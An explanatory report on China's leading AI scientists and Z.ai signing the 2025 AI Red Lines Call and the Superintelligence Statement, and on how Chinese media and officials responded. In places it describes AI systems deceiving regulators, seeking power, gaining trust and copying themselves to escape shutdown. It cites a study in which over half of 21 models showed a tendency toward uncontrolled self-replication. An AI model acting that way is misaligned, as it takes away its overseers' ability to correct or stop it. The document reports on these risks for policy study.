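# Chinese signatories of the 2025 AI red lines and superintelligence statements, and how China responded

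## Who the Chinese signatories are and what they had signed before

In the autumn of 2025, several of China's best-known AI scientists signed one or both of two international statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (the Red Lines Call) came out on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, and asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence (the Superintelligence Statement) followed on 22 October. It came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, and asked for a conditional prohibition on building superintelligence. The four most important Chinese signatories are the computer scientists Andrew Yao (姚期智), Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) and Zeng Yi (曾毅), and the policy scholar Xue Lan (薛澜). By September 2025, each had already signed at least three similar statements.

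### Some vocabulary

Superintelligence (超级智能) means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Chinese writers also use the terms 超智能 and 超级人工智能. Press accounts tend to set a lower threshold. For example, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, in The Nation (Thailand), defines it as reasoning and problem-solving beyond the human level, without requiring that the AI outperform all humans or do so on essentially all tasks.

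An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is always off limits. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise separates what people do with AI from what AI systems do on their own, such as replicating without authorisation or breaking into computers. The distinction matters in practice because a law that punishes users does little to stop a system from copying itself.

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote in *Science*, describes two ways this could happen. In the first, the reward signal used in training captures only part of what the developers want, so the system learns to pursue something else. A capable system could then win people's trust, gather resources and copy itself across servers until intervention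 no longer works. In the second, companies, governments and armies hand over important roles to AI because it is efficient.

Chinese officials who talk about keeping AI under human control may mean something broader than preventing a rogue system, and may not have one in mind at all. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal suggests that the Party leans towards a notion of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power.

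The word 安全 causes more trouble than any of these because it means both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to pick one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reprints a Chinese policy document in both Chinese and English. The English version mostly uses "AI safety" but in one place has "AI security research networks", while the Chinese uses 安全 for both. The word also has a broader meaning in regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out 安全 evaluations, which are mainly about politically sensitive content. A Chinese headline about AI 安全 can therefore be about extinction, hacking or censorship, and readers need the context to know which.

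### The four signatories

Yao has the greatest scientific standing, as China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2025 he was dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Graduates of his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, go on to some of the country's leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, which presumably makes him hard to dismiss in China but doesn't authorise him to speak for the government. Yao has also given his warnings in China. Singer and colleagues report that at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing "we are going to be eliminated".

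Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before joining Tsinghua, and he is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In July 2025, the signatory lists of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* identified him as chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua and dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio leads. He has the weakest visible ties to the state of the four.

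Yi Zeng has some of the most extensive institutional ties among the signatories. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and ethics. According to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile from a Singapore government conference on AI, he is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a board member of the national committee on the governance of next-generation AI, and holds expert roles at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Beijing Normal University still listed him as the Beijing institute's director around November 2025. The institute serves as a kind of AI safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models.

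Xue, a public policy scholar, is dean of Schwarzman College, which runs Tsinghua's international master's programme, and director of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, four years before the statements. The norms included a demand that AI always stay under human control.

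All four are academics, who tend to work more closely with the state in China than in Berkeley or Montreal. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, according to the Carnegie study. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Professors in that position can sign an international statement without speaking for Beijing, but they are less likely to sign one they expect Beijing to treat as hostile.

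### From the pause letter to Shanghai

The earliest of these texts is FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023. Its signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported. Zeng signed the letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The evidence for his signature is this memo, not a primary list. Within a month of the letter, the research centre he directs, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, had surveyed Chinese opinion on it. The centre's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) noted that some Chinese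 professionals had signed.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang and Zeng both appear on the Center's list of signatories, in *Statement on AI Risk*. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua as the three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories at the launch. Signatories endorsed a global priority but did not commit to any particular measure. A few days later, Zeng's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) proposed a Global AI Safety Committee that would include every country.

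The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced much more demanding texts. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started these meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. The first ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR. The signatories, including Yao, Zhang and Zeng, recommended that governments register all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one and of all its copies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses 将 ("will").

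All four signed at the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. This is the text that the organisers of the Red Lines Call would later cite. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories set out five lines, and left the list open for additions:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
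- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that do serious financial damage or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

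How strict the red lines are depends largely on the adverbs "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", which have no defined thresholds. The signatories themselves said that scientists still had to develop ways to test for the lines before any system came near them. Three of the five lines concern what a system is *able* to do, which is stricter than a ban on conduct, because a model that could replicate itself would be over the line even if it never had. The list does not forbid superintelligence itself. A system of any level of ability would be acceptable if its developers could show that it stayed within the five lines.

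Developers would be responsible for showing this. The signatories also proposed that governments register large training runs, that access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, and that developers and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account and names none of the officials, so it shows little more than that officials heard the proposal.

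Bengio and colleagues published the *Science* article two months later. They went beyond the Beijing text on one point, writing that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. The Chinese translation that Tsinghua published is milder, with 管理 (manage) for "license" and 暂停 (suspend) for "halt".

The Venice dialogue of September 2024 was mainly about institutions and procedures. Its participants called AI safety a global public good and asked for emergency agreements between national regulators, independent research on verification, and a "safety case" from developers, meaning a quantitative argument that would persuade other scientists that a system is safe. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross red lines such as the five in the Beijing text. The participants also wanted early-warning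 thresholds, set at the capability level where a model starts to approach a red line. For models above the thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) contains the full text, presents Zhang as one of the conveners, and lists Xue and Zeng as remote participants.

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, two months before the Red Lines Call. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose chief executive was himself a signatory, points out in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the danger largely in the future. But this time the scientists wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations,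 research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that are global and verifiable. A fifth dialogue followed in London in 2026.

In the table, "yes" means the name is on the organiser's list and "no" means it isn't. A question mark means no primary list shows whether the person signed.

| Statement | Yao | Zhang | Zeng | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | ? | ? | ? (yes, according to MIRI) | ? |
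| Extinction statement, May 2023 | ? | yes | yes | ? |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | yes | no (co-convened the meeting) | yes | yes |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Zhang's name is missing from the statement of a meeting he helped convene, so readers can't infer much from one missing name.

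### CnAISDA

Three of the four, Yao, Xue and Zeng, also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues profile them among the people who built the association, and MIRI names them as part of the association's leadership. Neither account includes Zhang.

CnAISDA's founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It mainly represents China abroad, and it also advises the government. Some of its members test AI models, but the network itself does not appear to. Its address and telephone number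 are at Tsinghua. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order.

In the document they presented in Paris, the founders asked scientists and governments to reach a consensus on risks and red lines, and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A Chinese body with official connections was therefore promoting something similar to the Red Lines Call seven months before it, which is evidence that the Call was not just a foreign idea that a few Chinese professors signed.

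It is less clear how official those connections are. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's public champion, wrote that it had government support, and the Carnegie study found the claim credible. But the study could not establish what the relationship was or which ministry was involved, though it suggested that it was possibly the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body. It also found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In the study's view, the government supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and people worried about catastrophe were a minority within Chinese AI policy.

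In July 2025, a month after the study, Huo Fupeng, who directs an NDRC centre for innovation, said at the World AI Conference that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. His statement fits the guess in the Carnegie study about the NDRC, but Huo did not say that his commission was the sponsor, and his remark does not show whether the support included any money or authority.

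## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Red Lines Call at the UN in New York on 22 September 2025. In four short paragraphs on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations. They add that many experts expect people to find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control of AI in the coming years. Their one request is that governments reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

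The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, the non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. None of them is Chinese. But Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, had started IDAIS with Yao, Zhang and Bengio, which presumably made it easier to approach the Chinese scientists.

### What the red lines might forbid

The Call does not include a list of prohibitions. The organisers give ten examples on their website, but they endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also warn that their explanations may not match every signatory's views. By signing, Yao and Xue therefore did not commit to any particular red line or to the organisers' idea of an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This probably made signatures easier to collect, but it also means a government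 could welcome the Call without changing anything it does.

One of the examples, taken from the 2024 Beijing statement, would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Engineers could still copy a model onto another server, and a company could still use AI to help build the next model if people approved it. But the rule would prohibit a model that copied itself to escape a shutdown and, as in the Beijing text, a model that was merely capable of doing so.

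This might have ruled out some existing systems. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models in situations that might lead them to replicate, such as a spike in demand or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Another example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of it. The organisers base it on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society document from 2018. Developers would have to make sure in advance that they could shut a system down. A company that runs a model only on its own servers could perhaps do this, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) probably couldn't, because it can't switch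 off other people's copies.

Other examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A red line against this would bind governments and armies more than AI companies, and the organisers point out that the United States and China agreed on the principle in 2024.

Someone would also have to check whether a system stays within the red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website that supports the campaign, describes how this might work. Regulators would first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrow the grey area between the two. This is easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", where even a persuasive answer might count. As in the Beijing statement, developers would then have to prove that their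 systems comply.

The post acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably couldn't do this, because they don't understand the models' inner workings well enough and users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. It says companies should then build different systems, just as a nuclear operator has to prove that a plant is safe before running it. If governments enforced the red lines this way, even a few prohibitions could keep much of the current technology off the market.

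### Who signed from China

The campaign's list includes Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue. It also includes four Chinese organisations: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the AI company Z.ai, and the Shanghai AI Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The list of signatories has grown since the launch and doesn't show when each one joined. The launch-day press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), gives totals of more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations. The website now gives more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Yao is the only mainland Chinese signatory named in the release, and it names no Chinese organisations. Zhang had also signed by launch day. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency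 news site, included BAAI among the organisations in its report that week.

The order of the list suggests when the other organisations signed. The first 60 or so names are almost alphabetical, and both Beijing institutions are among them. The rest are unsorted, as one would expect if the organisers added later signatories at the end. Z.ai is near the start of the unsorted names, and the Shanghai institute is further down, at about number 73. The Beijing institute therefore probably signed before the launch, and the Shanghai institute probably signed after it. Z.ai could have signed before or after.

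| Signatory | On the list at launch? |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | yes |
| Zeng Yi | unknown |
| Xue Lan | unknown |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | yes, or within days |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | probably |
| Z.ai | unclear |
| Shanghai AI Research Institute | probably not |

Two of the organisations already had close ties to this kind of work. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* noted that BAAI was a partner in the 2024 Beijing dialogue. Zeng runs the Beijing institute.

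Zeng is also the only one of the four scientists with a comment on the campaign's website. He wrote that red lines require "unity of knowing and acting" from people and AI alike, and that protecting present and future generations is a task for the whole world. The phrase usually translates 知行合一, a doctrine of the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who do not act on what they know do not really know it. Applied to governments, this is the familiar complaint that they make declarations and do not act on them.

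The reference to AI is more unusual, because most of the organisers' examples treat AI as something for people to restrain. Zeng seems to want AI systems themselves to act on the limits. His slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) contrasts "passive" risk prevention with an "active" effort to improve the symbiosis between people and machines. He apparently regards red lines as a starting point.

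### Why Z.ai's signature is different

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu (智谱), a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua and makes the GLM family of language models. It has since listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), this made it the first listed company in the world with general-purpose foundation models as its core business.

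Z.ai would itself have to follow the rules the Call asks for, whereas a professor who signs is mostly asking for rules that other people would have to follow. The company would need to show that its models stay within the lines, and hold back any that don't. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, but their companies are not on the list of organisations. Neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of Z.ai's main Chinese competitors.

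Zhipu had already signed the Seoul Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, and was the only Chinese company to do so, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary. The signatories made voluntary promises about their own conduct. They agreed to test their models for severe threats and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable.

The Red Lines Call contains no promise of that kind. Z.ai asked governments to regulate it along with its competitors, and until they do, it can keep releasing models. It has a commercial reason to prefer regulation to a promise of its own, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to those that don't. But Z.ai has more at stake than the professors if governments act. It publishes the weights of many of its models, including GLM-4.5, which came out two months before the Call, and a strict termination principle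 might end that practice.

### Coverage in China

Chinese media seem to have paid little attention to the launch. The only mainland report found was in English, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN. It has the same headline as AFP's 2025 report and almost the same opening. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' in open letter* (2025), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, also uses nearly identical wording.

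CGTN's opening paragraphs mention ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Yao or any other Chinese signatory, so a reader could easily take the Call for a purely Western initiative. The omission seems to come from the AFP report, whose opening doesn't mention them either. But Yao's name was in the press release, and CGTN's editors could have added it near the top if they had wanted a Chinese angle.

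Eight web searches in Chinese found no Chinese-language report of the Call. The search terms included 人工智能红线 and AI红线 (both meaning "AI red lines"), 全球呼吁 ("global call") and the signatories' names. The searches covered the news agency Xinhua, *Science and Technology Daily* and the technology site IT Home by name, but not The Paper or Caixin. The search index seems to cover Chinese news sites poorly, so some reports may well exist. The result is only weak evidence that editors ignored the Call, and even weaker evidence that anyone told them to.

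If mainland media outlets did ignore the call, one possible reason is that the organisers' press release prominently names Audrey Tang as "Taiwan's first Digital Minister", a title those outlets would not normally print unchanged.

Tsinghua has publicised other warnings by the same people. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese account of the London dialogue published in May, reports the participants' warning that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. No similar page on the Red Lines Call turned up. This may be because Zhang and Yao helped to found IDAIS but were only two of the hundreds of signatories to the Call.

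### What happened to the deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. The organisers chose a 2026 deadline because they expected the risks to grow quickly, citing forecasts that AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. But fifteen months is very short for an international treaty, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted an "uphill battle" at the launch.

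The organisers' plan was less ambitious than the Call itself. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clearer set. By the end of the year, they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing countries to launch them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by the Call's deadline for having the rules in operation.

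American opposition made even that difficult. Two days after the launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI, as Concordia AI reported. At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister called for a global consensus on AI governance.

The organisers report that they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in the first six months. They list Britain, India, Japan and Brazil among the governments represented at the workshops, but not China or the United States. They also claim that China's premier, Li Qiang, and the US vice president, JD Vance, have both voiced support for binding international guardrails, but they quote neither man. The claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios said.

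UN officials did take up the idea. Opening the Geneva dialogue in July, Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (UN text of his remarks, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*) and independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*).

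On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was the closest thing to the joint statement in the organisers' plan. Testing would help to enforce red lines, but a call for testing falls short of an agreement on what to prohibit.

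In November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would put the framework in late 2027, almost a year after the Red Lines Call's deadline, and it need not contain any prohibitions. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

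## The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after the Red Lines Call. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should stay in place until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in".

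In a short introduction, FLI writes that many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and lists what people fear from it, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. FLI says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and also know that others hold it, which can make them more willing to speak up. For that purpose, the choice of signatories matters more than the statement's exact wording.

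The statement had more than 700 signatories when the first news reports appeared. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the October newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives counts of over 15,000 by the end of that day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. FLI's later list of open letters puts the total at 134,015. None of these figures shows how many signatories are Chinese. The same list dates the statement 22 September 2025, the day the Red Lines Call came out, which adds to the confusion between the two.

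### How the prohibition would work

The prohibition could end only if both conditions were met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it, the prohibition would stay. Governments could also keep the prohibition after both conditions were met.

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether "public" means the people of each country or of the whole world. It also doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition or by when, whereas the Red Lines Call addressed governments and set them a deadline.

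The second condition, public buy-in, is especially hard to apply to China. FLI doesn't explain how to measure it in a country without competitive elections, and the poll it published with the statement covered only the United States. In that poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

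The pause letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause for six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. A laboratory could have waited six months, learned nothing about safety and started again. Under the 2025 statement, the passing of time alone would not end the prohibition, which could in principle last three months or a century.

The pause would have stopped the next generation of models at once, whereas the prohibition would let companies keep improving their models as long as they weren't developing superintelligence. It is unclear where that begins, because a developer often can't tell before training how capable a model will be, and the signatories set no limit on computing power or test scores that would settle the question.

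Red lines apply to particular uses and behaviours, whatever the system's level of ability. A fairly weak model that copies itself to another server without permission crosses one of the lines in the 2024 Beijing text, but the Superintelligence Statement doesn't cover it. If a company wanted to build a superintelligence and could show that it would stay within every red line, the Beijing text would allow it, but the Superintelligence Statement's prohibition would still apply until there was a scientific consensus and the public agreed. A scientist can therefore sign both without contradiction, and a government that accepts red lines hasn't accepted the prohibition.

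The organisers and their allies disagreed about whether to call the proposal a ban. The launch press release, which FLI later republished as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts "want to ban it". The difference is small in practice for now, because on either reading a company would be barred from building a system it can't show is safe. But Russell's version is probably easier to defend in China, where a professor could present his signature as support for safety requirements rather than opposition to AI development.

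### Which Chinese scientists signed

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report on the launch in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, named both and gave their positions at Tsinghua. FLI's newsletter also lists Yao, along with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The launch press release names about two dozen signatories, none of them Chinese, so journalists who relied on it alone would not have known that Chinese scientists had signed.

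There is no such confirmation for Zeng or Xue. FLI's press release and newsletter don't mention them, and neither man appears to have said publicly that he signed. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, mentions Zeng's signatures on the two 2023 statements but not this one. That is weak evidence that he didn't sign, since MIRI has an obvious interest in Chinese support for a prohibition. FLI named only a small fraction of the signatories in its announcements, so Xue's absence from them is almost no evidence that he didn't sign.

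Zeng seems to agree with much of the statement. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do it. He therefore thinks the statement's first condition has not been met. On the same panel, Xue called existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI fragmented and less effective than they should be. Neither view requires support for a prohibition.

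### Peng Zhang of Z.ai

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter lists "Peng Zhang", his name in Western order, among the AI company executives who signed, but doesn't name his company. He is Zhang Peng (张鹏), chief executive of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. FLI's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which compares eight AI companies, states this under Z.ai, and Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025) identifies Zhang Peng as Zhipu's chief executive.

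His signature is more unusual than those of the professors, because his Chinese company was the only one of the eight in FLI's comparison whose chief executive had signed. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but nobody from the leadership of those three companies had. FLI found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The newsletter does mention researchers from Meta, but they may have left by the time FLI made the comparison, which counts only current staff.

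Three weeks earlier, Zhang had told reporters that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He also thought the concept was too vague to tie to a date. A system that surpassed people only in some respects would not meet FLI's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming all humans on essentially all tasks. So Zhang could support the prohibition and still expect his company to build what he calls superintelligence. His signature may restrict Z.ai less than it seems to, at least in the next few years.

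He signed as an individual, while Z.ai signed the Red Lines Call as an organisation. But a chief executive has more say over what his company builds than its researchers do. People could reasonably hold him to his signature if Z.ai announced that it was trying to build superintelligence as FLI defines it.

| Person | Signed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | yes | newsletter of the Future of Life Institute; Asia Business Daily |
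| Zhang Ya-Qin | yes | Asia Business Daily |
| Peng Zhang | yes | newsletter and company comparison of the Future of Life Institute |
| Zeng Yi | unconfirmed | shares many of the concerns, but no record that he signed |
| Xue Lan | unconfirmed | no record that he signed |

### How FLI checks signatures

Anyone can sign a Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter online, so a listed name alone doesn't prove that the person signed. FLI says it checks the email address behind every signature it publishes, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared online that they signed.

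The extra step matters more for Chinese names than for most. Peng Zhang and Yi Zeng are common names when written in the Latin alphabet, so without an affiliation a reader couldn't tell the head of an AI company from a student. FLI's company comparison makes clear which Peng Zhang signed.

Chinese journalists had questioned FLI's checks before. In March 2023, journalists at Founder Park, a channel of the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), submitted an invented name to the pause letter. They received an automatic reply and couldn't tell whether a person would review the entry later. The test therefore showed that anyone could submit a false name, but not that FLI would publish it. They also wrote that many of the people listed hadn't known they had signed, and that the total had dropped from 1,125 to 1,123 before their article came out, which might mean that FLI was removing false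 entries. Their article, which reappeared as NetEase's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究* (2026), is a reason not to trust an early list, but it isn't evidence against Yao's or Zhang's signature two and a half years later.

### How the news reached Chinese readers

Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), a mainland site, relayed the *Financial Times* report in Chinese. Searches found neither its article nor any other Chinese-language news report from 22 to 31 October. It is therefore unclear whether Chinese editors first wrote 禁止 (prohibit) or 暂停 (pause), how prominently they named Yao and Zhang, and whether anyone interviewed them. As with the Red Lines Call, the lack of results may reflect the limits of search engines more than Chinese editors' decisions.

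The Hong Kong edition of China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, ran Bloomberg's English-language story *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025) on the afternoon of the first day. So there was no blanket order against mentioning the statement, at least not one that covered English-language pages in Hong Kong. The story uses "ban" in its headline and "prohibition" further down, and its opening sentence mentions safety but not public buy-in. The opening names Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon and Hinton, but no Chinese scientist.

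Less than two hours later, RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, published *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). RTHK wrote in the headline that the signatories urged caution, which is too weak, and in the first sentence that they called for "an end to the development" of the technology, which leaves out the possibility of lifting the prohibition. It also led with Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Bannon.

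*Asia Business Daily* gave the Chinese signatories more attention. Its article, which drew on CNBC, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, mentioned Yao and Zhang in the fifth paragraph and presented their signatures as notable because competition between the United States and China had intensified after DeepSeek's success. The headline uses the words "must stop", but the article describes a ban with both conditions. It quotes only Tegmark by name. He had told the *Financial Times* that people increasingly saw the machines themselves, rather than rival companies or countries, as the greatest threat. Yao's and Zhang's signatures are useful evidence for that claim, but the newspaper didn't ask either of them why he had signed.

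The choice of verb changes what the signatories appear to want. 禁止 suggests a legal prohibition, 暂停 a temporary stop, and 暂缓 that developers should hold off for now. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), the dialogue that People's Daily published the following January, uses 暂缓, the mildest of the three. A mild verb on its own is poor evidence of censorship or political caution, because journalists in both China and the United States seem to use these words loosely. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) also uses a mild term, describing a "pause" until superintelligence is proven safe and controllable, while Fortune (2023) had called the six-month pause a "ban".

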